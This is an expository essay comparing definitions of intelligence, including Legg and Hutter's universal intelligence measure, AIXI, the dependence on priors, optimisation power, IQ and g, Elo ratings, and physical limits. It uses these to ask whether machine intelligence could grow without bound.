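# Is intelligence unbounded growth in capability? The debate and the "if you're so smart, why aren't you rich" objection

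## The two views of intelligence and the question between them

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), like the psychologists before them, use the word "intelligence" for several different things. The differences are often harmless, but they matter when somebody predicts that machines will become more and more intelligent with no obvious stopping point. That prediction assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, like height or the speed of a computer chip, and that it can keep increasing. Being good at one's job is not obviously a single quantity, since a good nurse and a good locksmith have different skills rather than different amounts of one thing. The debate is about whether intelligence is more like height or more like being good at a job.

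We can compare the rival answers by asking which of three examples is the most intelligent. A chess engine plays chess better than any human and does nothing else. A village trader deals in grain and cloth, knows which of her customers pay their debts, and makes a good living. A physicist reasons brilliantly about abstract matters, gets the top score in every mental test he takes, and lives on an ordinary salary.

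### One ability or many skills

On the goal-achievement view, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter (2006) reached this definition in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* by looking for what well-known psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. The chess engine does badly by this standard. Legg and Hutter argued that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have a very low overall score because it is useless at everything except chess. To compare the trader with the physicist, one would have to put both of them in many situations, such as a laboratory, a market stall, a shipwreck and a foreign law court, and see who copes better overall. Nobody can run that test in full, but on this view it has an answer. The view also allows for a machine that copes in more kinds of situation than the physicist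 does, and for another that copes in more still. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes machine intelligence as a continuum that extends past the human level towards a theoretical endpoint.

Other writers think the comparison is already mistaken when it puts the trader in a laboratory. On the bounded-skill view, intelligence is skill, or skill at learning, that fits particular environments and works with limited time, memory and information. Much of the trader's skill is knowledge of one village, and in a city she would have to start again. The physicist likewise depends on universities, instruments and colleagues who check his sums, and the chess engine is superbly suited to chess. Someone who holds this view can still say that one system is better than another, but only after naming the tasks and conditions. They would say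 the question of which of the three is simply the most intelligent is incomplete without these.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, comes close to this position for practical reasons. The same AI system can excel at some tasks and do poorly at others, a profile researchers call "jagged". The paper therefore recommends watching a few dangerous abilities, namely cyberattack, virology and autonomous AI research, instead of waiting for "artificial general intelligence" to arrive.

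The two sides could agree about every performance by the engine, the trader and the physicist, and still disagree about whether those performances add up to an amount of intelligence.

### Agents, environments, goals and tasks

The dispute is hard to state without some vocabulary from AI research. An *agent* is the thing that acts and whose intelligence is in question. Its *environment* is the situation it has to deal with, which Legg and Hutter allow to be as large as a whole complex world or as small as a game of noughts and crosses. The agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent observes the response before acting again. The chess engine's environment is the board, the rules and the opponent, while the trader's is the market, her suppliers, the weather and the neighbours.

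A *goal* is a standard that makes some outcomes better than others for the agent. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would have no observable consequences. They therefore needed a way to give a goal to any agent, even one that can't understand a goal explained in words, such as a dog or a cat. Their solution works like animal training. With each observation, the environment sends the agent a number, the *reward*, which indicates how good its present situation is, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The scheme doesn't specify what earns the reward, so it can cover winning a game, solving a puzzle or turning a profit.

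A *task* is an environment together with a goal. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing as fast as possible are different tasks, even though the board and rules are the same. A first-rate engine that kept playing to win would fail completely at the second.

Nobody has stated the trader's task in full, as somebody has for the chess engine. She may want money, her neighbours' respect, or to be home by four. An observer has to decide which goal to use before scoring her, and she may be a brilliant success or a middling one depending on that choice.

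### Intelligence, capability, power and success

People may call someone "smart" for reasoning well, passing hard exams, reaching a top position, or winning a gamble. Much of the argument about superintelligent machines comes from switching between these four meanings.

*Capability* is what a system can do on stated tasks under stated conditions. For example, the engine can beat a grandmaster when it has a laptop and a minute per move. Capability depends a good deal on those conditions. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as their technology, education and textbooks improve, so "human level" keeps changing. The physicist gets far more done with a computer than without one, but few people would say that switching it on made him more intelligent.

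*Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes, including through money, authority and other people's cooperation. The trader can get the road mended because half the village owes her a favour. The physicist may be unable to get his department to replace even minor equipment. *Success* is getting what one wanted, on one occasion or over a life, and it depends on luck, on rivals and on how much one wanted. A trader who loses her stock in a flood has failed, though she is as able as before. Success doesn't require power either, since a hermit may succeed completely without any.

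The remaining term, *intelligence*, is the one in dispute. The bounded-skill view treats it as close to capability. The goal-achievement view defines it in terms of average success across many environments, not just the agent's own.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point and concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means something like skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people do not have the most of it. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes. He argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that lead large numbers of people to collaborate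 with someone, and much less from that person's skill at scheming.

He may have conceded too quickly. A president's record comes from a single environment, in which others obey him because of his office. The same definition might rank him quite differently if he were tested without that office in a hundred other situations. This reply saves the goal-achievement view from equating intelligence with power, but the more environments the average includes, the less useful it is for predicting what an agent will get done in its actual environment.

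### What an IQ score measures

IQ is a poor model for intelligence as an amount, although people who think of intelligence that way often have IQ in mind. An IQ (intelligence quotient) score is based on a person's rank in a population. The tester compares the person's number of correct answers with those of a large sample, then converts the resulting rank to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. Because the scores are based on rank, someone with an IQ of 100 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 50, just as a runner who finishes fifth is not necessarily twice as fast as one who finishes tenth.

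The IQ scale also has a practical upper limit. On a bell curve, the top-ranked person among eight billion would have an IQ of roughly 195, and real tests become unreliable well below that. For a machine, "an IQ of 1,000" would mean a rank in a population far larger than any that exists.

The ceiling on IQ comes from how the scale is defined, and it doesn't show that the ability being measured can't grow. Over the twentieth century, people in most parts of the world got better at IQ tests by about three points a decade, but the average IQ stayed at 100 because test publishers kept resetting it.

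A more serious candidate for the "one thing" comes from how scores on different tests are related. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, even when the tests seem as different as a vocabulary quiz and a pattern puzzle. The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that the finding has held up ever since, and that John Carroll found positive correlations in every one of the more than 400 twentieth-century studies he re-analysed. The *general factor*, or *g*, is the statistical factor that reflects these correlations. It accounts for around 40 per cent of the differences between people's scores. The rest comes from talent for a type of test, such as memory tests, from skill at the particular test, and from measurement error, including luck on the day.

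Whether *g* could keep growing depends partly on what causes the correlations, which Deary and colleagues say nobody yet knows. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* sets out two possibilities. Most statistical models treat *g* as a real attribute that causes people's performance on the tests, but it could instead be a summary of that performance. In the first case, *g* is like the temperature of a room, which causes the readings of all the thermometers in it and can be turned up directly. In the second, it is like a cost-of-living index, which is calculated from prices, doesn't cause them, and can be raised only by raising the prices of individual items.

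Even if *g* turns out to be like temperature, it describes differences among people, whose brains all follow roughly the same design. It gives no reason to expect the same abilities to go together in a machine, and the chess engine is a counterexample because it has one superhuman ability and lacks the rest. Legg and Hutter similarly observe that feats of memory and calculation, which people once took for hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a computer. The general factor is good evidence that abilities go together in humans, but we have to study machines to find out whether the same is true of them.

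### Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and the proverb

A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive field, but definitions differ on how far. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes one that requires the system to surpass the cleverest human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

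Besides setting different thresholds, the two definitions differ in whether they need a scale of intelligence. The definition that places superintelligence as far above humans as humans are above mice needs a scale that covers mice, people and machines. The definition based on outperforming experts needs only a list of tasks and a winner for each. A system that beat the engine at chess, the trader at trading and the physicist at physics would be ahead of each of them on all three tasks, however the tasks were weighted. Someone who holds the bounded-skill view can therefore make sense of superintelligence. But on that view it is hard to say which of two such systems is more intelligent if each is better than the other at something.

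An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by AI systems that design better AI systems. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) describes years of AI progress happening in months or less. The process requires AI systems to get better at one job, designing AI systems. The two views differ on how much else would improve along with it.

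Both ideas face an old retort. Barry Popik's *If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?* traces the saying back to at least 1927, when an Iowa newspaper printed it with a drawing of a hobo, and records the variant "why ain't you President?" from 1939. The taunt assumes that smart people get rich, and so implies that its target is not so smart. Cafe Hayek (2020) reprints a 1990 line in which the economist Deirdre McCloskey used it in roughly this way against experts who believe they can engineer society.

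In the debate about machines, the proverb is used to challenge its own assumption that smart people get what they want. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and, as Dwarkesh recalls, died in poverty, but that doesn't show he was stupid. If intelligence doesn't guarantee that people get what they want, a machine might be a far better physicist than any human and still have no more say than a human physicist over what happens in the world.

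## Intelligence as the general ability to achieve goals

The phrase "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" is not yet precise enough to rank agents. To compare the chess engine with the trader, we have to decide how to score an agent in one environment, which environments to include, and how much weight to give each. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) makes these choices and combines them in one equation. It is the most exact version of the goal-achievement view, and it makes it possible to see exactly where the view is weak.

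### Scoring an agent in one environment

One of their illustrations is a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be no heads, one head or two. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess one head every time. With biased coins that policy may be poor, and a good player would eventually notice the bias and change the guess. The player isn't told whether the coins are fair, because the aim is to measure how well an agent copes when it has to find such things out.

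Which agent scores higher can depend on how much weight later rewards get, because agents can earn at different times. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and sticks to it. Another spends 80 rounds experimenting, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent leads 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds, the experimenter leads 936 to 900.

The usual remedy is to shrink each reward by a fixed percentage for every round of delay. But someone has to choose the percentage, and one that suits noughts and crosses gives too little weight to later rewards in chess. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment gives rewards on its own schedule, and the agent's score is its expected total reward.

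Legg and Hutter have the reward come from the environment, which is an odd description of the world. A market contains no number that measures how well a trader's day is going, and the pain of touching a hot stove arises in the person who touches it. Legg and Hutter agree that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They include this goal system in the environment partly for simplicity, since a tester can then specify a complete test just by specifying an environment. The goal system also has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that could set its own reward would choose the maximum and get a perfect result in every environment. They suggest that the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

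The same situation with a different goal therefore counts as a different environment, so averaging over environments also averages over goals. The score measures how well an agent would pursue whatever goal it was given, and doesn't specify where the agent's own goals come from.

### The formula

The score of an agent π, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

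where Σ means that one adds up the results for every computable environment μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.

An environment is *computable* if a computer program can work out the probability of each thing that might happen next. A random environment can be computable, since a very short program can output the one-half probability of heads for a fair coin even though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter considered admitting every possible environment, computable or not. Some of those have no finite description, so nobody could run them as tests, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. They also point out that nobody has found a physical process that isn't computable.

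K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a few words of code can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits would print them.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many environments can't have equal shares. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also reward people for following this rule. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial can produce 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58, but a test-taker who wrote 58 would get no marks. Under Legg and Hutter's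 weights, an agent that favours simple explanations scores higher on average.

The average matters because a sensible choice can end badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets each note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, without knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. That player does better in this game, but the intelligent player's habits do better across most games, and the score is meant to reflect that. One person's fortune is therefore weak evidence of their score.

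To see how the sum works, suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A is excellent in the simplest one and poor in the others, while agent B is mediocre in the simplest one and good in the others.

| | Complexity | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Environment 2 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
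| Environment 3 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Score** | | | **0.525** | **0.5125** |

A's total score is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and B's is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1125 = 0.5125. A scores slightly higher overall, although B does better in two of the three environments.

### Breadth without human traits

Legg and Hutter test their formula on a series of toy agents. The least intelligent agent, apart from those that try to do badly, acts at random. A slightly better one keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks one at random. This agent should beat the random one in almost every environment, because almost all of them have some regularity that the table can capture. It also outscores Deep Blue, which can't exploit even a trivial pattern outside chess.

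They then give the table-keeper a longer memory, so that it can learn, for example, that alternating between "up" and "down" earns a reward. Next they let it look two steps ahead, and illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward each round. Climbing brings nothing, but the ride down in the next round brings a much larger reward. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs.

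Memory and foresight raise the score because they help in many environments. This is the best reason to think that intelligence is more than a collection of separate skills. It also explains why breadth is valuable to an agent that doesn't know what it will face. If somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. However, this evidence comes from toy agents, and Legg and Hutter say it is usually difficult to prove which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

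The formula has no term for language, eyesight, a body or a brain. An agent is anything that turns a history of observations and rewards into a next action, so one can ask how a fly, a robot or a chatbot would score on the same scale as a person. People aren't guaranteed to score near the top. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter raise the possibility that some learning algorithms would outscore it, which a test designed around human abilities would rule out in advance. They say only experiments could settle the question.

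Legg and Hutter are just as indifferent to how an agent gets its results. The philosopher Ned Block objected to behavioural tests of intelligence by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine succeeded in a wide enough range of environments, they would not care that it used a table. For similar reasons, they reject definitions that require an agent to make good use of limited resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent. They think efficiency is desirable but distinct from intelligence. Someone who holds the bounded-skill view would say that this leaves out the main difficulty any real agent faces, which is working with limited resources.

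### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

A theoretical agent called *AIXI* achieves the highest possible score. Hutter had defined AIXI some years earlier, and the formula for the score was developed from that work.

AIXI starts with a list of every computable environment it might be in and gives each a starting probability based on its complexity, as in the formula. In the coin game, the list includes fair coins, coins with every computable degree of bias, coins that alternate between heads and tails, and infinitely many stranger environments. After each toss, AIXI drops the environments that could not have produced what it saw and raises the probability of those that predicted it well. To choose its next action, it considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, weights each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

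This procedure also determines when AIXI experiments. AIXI tries something new when the information is likely to be worth the reward it gives up, as Genewein and colleagues explain, and it stops once it is sure enough of its surroundings. No agent has a better weighted average across environments, but AIXI doesn't get the best result in every one. If both coins happen to have two heads, an agent that always guesses "two" may beat it in the early rounds.

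No computer can run AIXI, because it requires the complexity of each environment, which is the length of the shortest program that describes it. No general method can find that length, because a search through all the shorter programs would include some that run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones will eventually stop. Even if all the complexities were known, the planning would be infeasible in practice. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses in each round, looking just ten rounds ahead would mean considering 10^20 courses of events.

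The score contains the same complexity term, so nobody can calculate it exactly for any real agent. A tester could estimate it by running the agent through a large sample of randomly generated environments. Another approach is to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses such a measure to grade letter puzzles. The series "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and harder series have higher values. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave sensible results with human test-takers. But people taking the C-Test only work out patterns, and their answers don't affect what happens next.

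Genewein and colleagues defend AIXI as a limit that real systems can approach. Researchers have written algorithms that are guaranteed to get closer to it with more computing power, though the brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of computing power to make steady gains. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't enough on its own for an engineer to build a modern engine. They also argue that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a rough, computationally feasible version of AIXI's prediction method, which could then be combined with explicit planning. They describe this argument as incomplete.

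AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world it acts in, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Other researchers have recently extended the framework to deal with this.

### The choice of programming language

The length of the shortest description of an environment depends on the language used to write it. Chess takes only a few bits to describe in a programming language with a built-in command for it, but more in a language where the rules must be written out. Legg and Hutter call the machine that runs the programs the *reference machine*, and the formula doesn't specify which one to use.

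Any general-purpose language can run programs from another with the help of a translator, so the complexities of an environment in the two languages differ by at most the length of a translator. That limit is good enough for many purposes. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of two bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of four, and a difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10^30.

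In the three-environment example, suppose that another language describes environment 1 in three bits, environment 2 in two and environment 3 in one. The weights are then 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. A scores 0.1125 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2625, and B scores 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.70. A narrowly beat B under the first language but now loses by a wide margin, even though the agents and environments are the same and the two languages' description lengths for each environment differ by at most two bits.

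Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2006 that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) examined different *priors*, or sets of starting probabilities for environments, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* and found that the worst cases are as bad as possible. These probabilities serve as both AIXI's initial beliefs and the weights in the score.

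One of their proofs applies to any version of AIXI. If its first action is, say, "left", there is an environment in which "left" leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. This environment is computable, so it is on the list, and a prior can give it nearly all of the weight. Under that prior, that version of AIXI scores almost 0, and an agent that starts with "right" scores almost 1.

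A bad prior can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI is convinced that any departure from a certain routine will probably bring zero reward forever. AIXI sticks to the routine as long as it expects at least a little reward from it, and never finds out that this belief is false because it would have to depart from the routine to test it. If the task is to predict a series of 0s and 1s, and the routine gets a third of them right, AIXI will also get a third right, whereas random guessing would get half.

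They show, conversely, that any policy a computer can run, even doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes with a suitable choice of prior. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", although one of them co-invented the measure.

One agent can be ranked above another without weights if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This can work for a short list of tasks, such as chess, trading and physics. Leike and Hutter prove that it never works for the full set of computable environments, because wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. Ranking agents over the full set therefore requires weights. Legg and Hutter also use the weights to answer the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a result about averages in which every problem counts equally.

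A defender can reply that these priors are contrived, since nobody would pick a language with a special short command for a world that punishes "left". Legg and Hutter expect that switching from one simple reference machine to another would make little difference to agents that are good at a wide range of things. They may well be right, because the 2015 proofs only show what can happen under some prior, not how often two reasonable languages would lead to different rankings of two real systems. But nobody has proved Legg and Hutter's expectation either, and a proof would first require defining which languages are reasonable.

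Attempts to identify the most natural machines have not gone well. Markus Müller supposed that machines simulate one another at random, with short translators more likely than long ones, and asked which machines would come up most often in the long run. The calculation had no stable answer. Another proposal is to accept only languages with short translators to and from a standard language, but someone still has to choose the standard.

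Requiring short translators between languages also rules out fewer dogmatic priors than one would hope. Suppose a dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a set routine until its expected reward falls below one in a thousand. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the language behind that prior needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard language's programs. The translator in the other direction gets longer as the routine gets more complicated, so a very simple routine, such as "always do nothing", adds little to its length.

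Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, and that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. This more practical approach would probably settle most comparisons that anyone cares about. But it would make the measure depend on human interests, when much of its appeal was that it didn't, and it comes close to the bounded-skill view that one must name the tasks first. The theory gives "more intelligent" a definite meaning once someone has fixed the weights, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be.

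### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed a measure that begins with what a system actually brings about. To find a system's *optimisation power*, one ranks all the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences and asks what share of them is at least as good as the outcome it achieved. The smaller the share, the greater the power. The unit is the bit, and each bit stands for one halving:

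optimisation power = log₂(1 ÷ share)

An outcome in the best half counts as 1 bit. An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power.

Suppose a safe has a dial with 1,024 settings and only one opens it. A thief who opens the safe has hit the best 1 in 1,024 settings, which is 10 bits of optimisation power. That figure depends on the thief's preferences. If he had wanted the safe to stay shut, 1,023 settings would have worked, so keeping it shut would have taken almost no optimisation power.

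The figure also depends on the *measure* over outcomes, meaning how much each one counts. Someone who doesn't care about dial settings might recognise only two outcomes, "open" and "shut", and weight them equally, which would make the same theft worth 1 bit. Counting dial settings seems natural for a safe, but it's much less clear how to count the possible outcomes of a trader's year or a government's term of office, and dividing them up differently could change the number of bits enormously. The choice of prior in the Legg–Hutter score raises the same kind of difficulty, because it also requires someone to decide how much each possibility counts before calculating the score.

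The two measures otherwise capture different things. Optimisation power describes a result, so a thief who spins the dial once and gets lucky scores the same 10 bits as an expert. We would want to see him open several safes before we credited him with skill. Optimisation power also doesn't require breadth, and an expert safe-breaker might be helpless at everything else. To estimate general intelligence from bits, we would have to look at many results in many fields and decide how to combine them.

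### Bostrom's instrumental rationality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a looser definition in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He takes intelligence to mean something like *instrumental rationality*, which is skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. The trader shows it when she foresees that rain will delay the grain carts, buys early, and lends a neighbour her mule because she will need his help with the road. Her reasoning is instrumental because she uses it to pursue her ends, not to evaluate them. Bostrom needs this definition because he goes on to argue, with some caveats, that a machine's intelligence hardly restricts what its final goals can be.

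Legg and Hutter's formula and Yudkowsky's bits both measure an agent by its results. Bostrom's definition refers to abilities that help produce results but don't guarantee them. A brilliant planner in a prison cell achieves very little and earns few bits of optimisation power, but he plans as well as he did before his arrest. Bostrom's definition therefore matches ordinary usage and keeps intelligence separate from power. It is also less useful for prediction, because what someone will get done depends on his circumstances as well as how well he plans.

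The definition also provides no scale for comparing intelligence. One machine can be better at prediction and another at planning, and "instrumental rationality" doesn't determine which is more intelligent. To compare them, someone would have to test both on particular problems and decide how much each problem counts.

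## Whether intelligence has an upper limit

The Legg–Hutter intelligence score has a maximum, so it offers little support for the view that machine intelligence will grow without limit. No agent can score more than 1 or higher than AIXI. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) accepted that this limit, taken at face value, would make an intelligence explosion impossible, but he asked whether to take it at face value.

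Arguments about limits to intelligence often mix up three claims: that it has no maximum, that it has a maximum far above human level, and that the most capable humans have almost reached the maximum. Only the third conflicts with predictions of superintelligence, since a maximum far above human level would still leave room for a superintelligent system.

### Small worlds and the open world

The figure of 1 comes from Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, so it isn't evidence for any of these claims. The important questions are whether there is a best way to act and how hard it is to find, which Hutter examines in worlds of increasing richness.

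His simplest world contains only games of noughts and crosses. A player can find the best strategy there by working backwards from the finished boards, each labelled as a win, a draw or a loss. A board with one move left gets the label of the best result that the player whose turn it is can reach. The same rule then labels boards with two moves left, and so on back to the empty board. Nine squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer finishes almost at once, and plenty of children find a perfect strategy without one. Nobody can play more intelligently than that, so a machine that thinks a million times faster will reach its decisions sooner but won't make better ones.

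Chess has a perfect strategy too, and the same backward method, known as *minimax*, would find it. But if each player has about 30 legal moves per turn, there are more than 10^29 ways to play the first ten moves on each side. Real players can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks there may be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect player of the board game Go. He says it's easy to design a game that even a computer made from everything we could ever reach couldn't play perfectly.

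Both games have a maximum level of play. An attentive child can reach it in one of them, but in chess it is above the level of the world champion. We know this because chess engines play better than the champion.

The real world is far richer than chess, and Hutter says the scale of intelligence may be unbounded there, though he admits that this is hard to argue rigorously. AIXI still has the highest Legg–Hutter score, since the score already covers every computable environment. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines can approach its score but never reach it. In this narrow sense, a better machine is always possible, though none can exceed AIXI's score. If matter and energy are limited, however, only a finite number of different machines are possible, and at least one of them would have a score that no other could beat.

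Some definitions of superintelligence define it as the upper limit of intelligence. Hector Zenil of King's College London, interviewed in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), describes it as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible. A system that met this standard could not improve on it, and would still predict fair coin tosses no better than people do.

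### Changing the scale

Suppose a chess program improves from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999, on a scale where 1 is perfect play. Its gains get smaller each time. Hutter shows what happens if we take the program's score, I, and convert it to

1/(1 − I)

The three scores become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the new score grows without limit as the program approaches perfect play. The program makes the same moves whichever scale we use, and both scales rank players in the same order. Only the gaps between players differ, so growth can be "unbounded" just because of the scale we chose.

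Hutter prefers the original scale. To him, a program that gains 0.001 seems just a tiny bit more intelligent than before, and a perfect program seems a thousand times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more. His argument appeals to intuition, which favours the converted scale in other cases. If one airline lands safely on 99.9 per cent of flights and another on 99.9999 per cent, their rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the first crashes a thousand times as often. A passenger would care about the converted numbers, 1,000 and 1,000,000.

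The same freedom to choose a scale affects forecasts about AI. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticises Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for writing about the value of "linearly increasing intelligence", because the phrase is meaningful only on a scale where equal steps are equal amounts. Altman also wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that scale, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Someone who measured intelligence by the resources themselves would rank the models in the same order but conclude that intelligence had grown tenfold each time.

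The essay similarly objects to Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of successive GPT models to a preschooler, an elementary-school pupil and a "smart high schooler". Children pass through those stages in order, but that doesn't show that the stages are distances along a single line.

### How a small lead can decide a contest

Chess players avoid the problem of an absolute scale by rating players against one another. In the Elo system, the difference D between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, with 1 for a win and a half for a draw:

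expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 rating points gives the stronger player an expected score of 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 800 gives 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99, and a lead of 1,200 gives about 0.999. Each extra 400 points therefore cuts the weaker player's expected score to roughly a tenth of its previous value, and the formula sets no maximum rating.

But play in a game may reach a point where it can't improve. Suppose a perfect noughts-and-crosses player faces someone who loses eight games in ten and draws the other two. The perfect player averages 0.9 per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points, and more thought can't increase it. An Elo rating compares a player with opponents, so it doesn't measure how far any of them is from perfect play.

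A relative measure does show who wins, and Hutter thinks this may matter more than the absolute score. He suggests that in a society of agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which agents survive or gain power. He offers a weak analogy, as he calls it, to sports in which a split second separates the winner from everyone else.

In a simple example, two players play until one of them makes a mistake and loses. One player errs on one move in 1,000 and the other on one in 10,000, so their accuracy is 99.9 and 99.99 per cent. The more accurate player wins about ten games out of eleven, as a 400-point Elo lead would predict. In this contest, the converted scores of 1,000 and 10,000 moves per error predict the result much better than the original percentages.

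How much a small advantage in skill matters depends on how the contest rewards it. If each player instead earned a dollar for every correct move, the better one would earn less than 0.1 per cent more. A trader who is slightly better than her rival at judging the value of grain will earn slightly more if customers divide their business between them, but she may get all of it if a single large buyer gives the whole contract to the best offer. A limit on intelligence therefore does not limit how unequally power can be shared. However, a small lead matters only if there is still room for error, since two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw.

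### How far the limit is above us

Hutter leaves open how close humans are to the maximum possible intelligence. We may score so low that machines could improve enormously before they got near it. Or we may already be close, in which case a machine with vast computing power, but with senses and means of action much like ours, would be more intelligent than we are without being incomprehensible. He notes that behaviour people once called irrational often turns out to be sensible once somebody identifies the right goal, so perhaps we are near-optimal, though he doubts it.

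The observation about goals is weak evidence that human intelligence is close to perfect, because almost any behaviour can be made to look optimal if the goal is chosen afterwards. Hutter counters that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and that the difference isn't only speed. He knows of no good argument that the series should end with humans. This is a reason not to assume the limit is near, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is.

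Genewein and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, list constraints that would apply to any intelligent system. Physics limits how fast information can travel, how little energy a computation can use, how fast a computer can run, and how much information fits into a finite space. Light travels only about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a signal would need at least a ten-thousandth of a second to cross a computer 30 kilometres wide. Physical processes also take time. If nobody can simulate a drug's effects accurately, finding out how patients are doing after five years takes five years, however fast the researcher thinks. Construction takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter can't be produced with a finite supply of them. Measurements have limited precision, which restricts how well anyone can predict or control what happens next.

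The remaining limits come from mathematics. Some problems seem to need an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. A trader looking for the shortest round trip through 20 towns has about 60 million billion routes to choose from. Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits often matter less in practice, because a good approximate answer may take far less work. The trader can find a decent route without proving that it is the shortest. A stricter limit is that no general method can answer some well-defined questions, such as which programs eventually stop.

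These constraints rule out a machine that knows everything or can do anything, but they don't imply a limit near human level. Genewein and colleagues concede that the constraints also don't easily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

Their case that machines are unlikely to stop near the human level rests on six advantages of digital systems, all of which increase with better or more plentiful computers:

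- They can take in and produce information much faster, and some already read several books in seconds.
- They can process it faster, by doing each step sooner or by doing more steps at once.
- They can hold far more in working memory and memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move from one computer to another.
- People can copy them exactly, along with everything they have learned.
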